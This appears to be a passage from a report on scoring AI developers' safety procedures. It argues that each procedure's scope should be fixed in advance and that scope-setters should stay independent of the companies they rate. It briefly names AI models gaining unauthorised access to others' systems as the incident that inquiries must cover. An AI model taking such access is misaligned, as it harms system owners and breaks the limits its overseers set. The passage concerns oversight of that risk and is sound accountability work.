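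Coders can make it harder for a developer to earn a high code with a narrow procedure by fixing the scope of each procedure before they look at any company. To earn a 3 for incident inquiries, for example, a developer might have to cover every case in which its models gain unauthorised access to someone else's systems, both during testing and after release. A developer that covered less would get a lower code, even if its investigator were fully independent. The people who set these scopes should not take money from the companies they score or help to write their policies.
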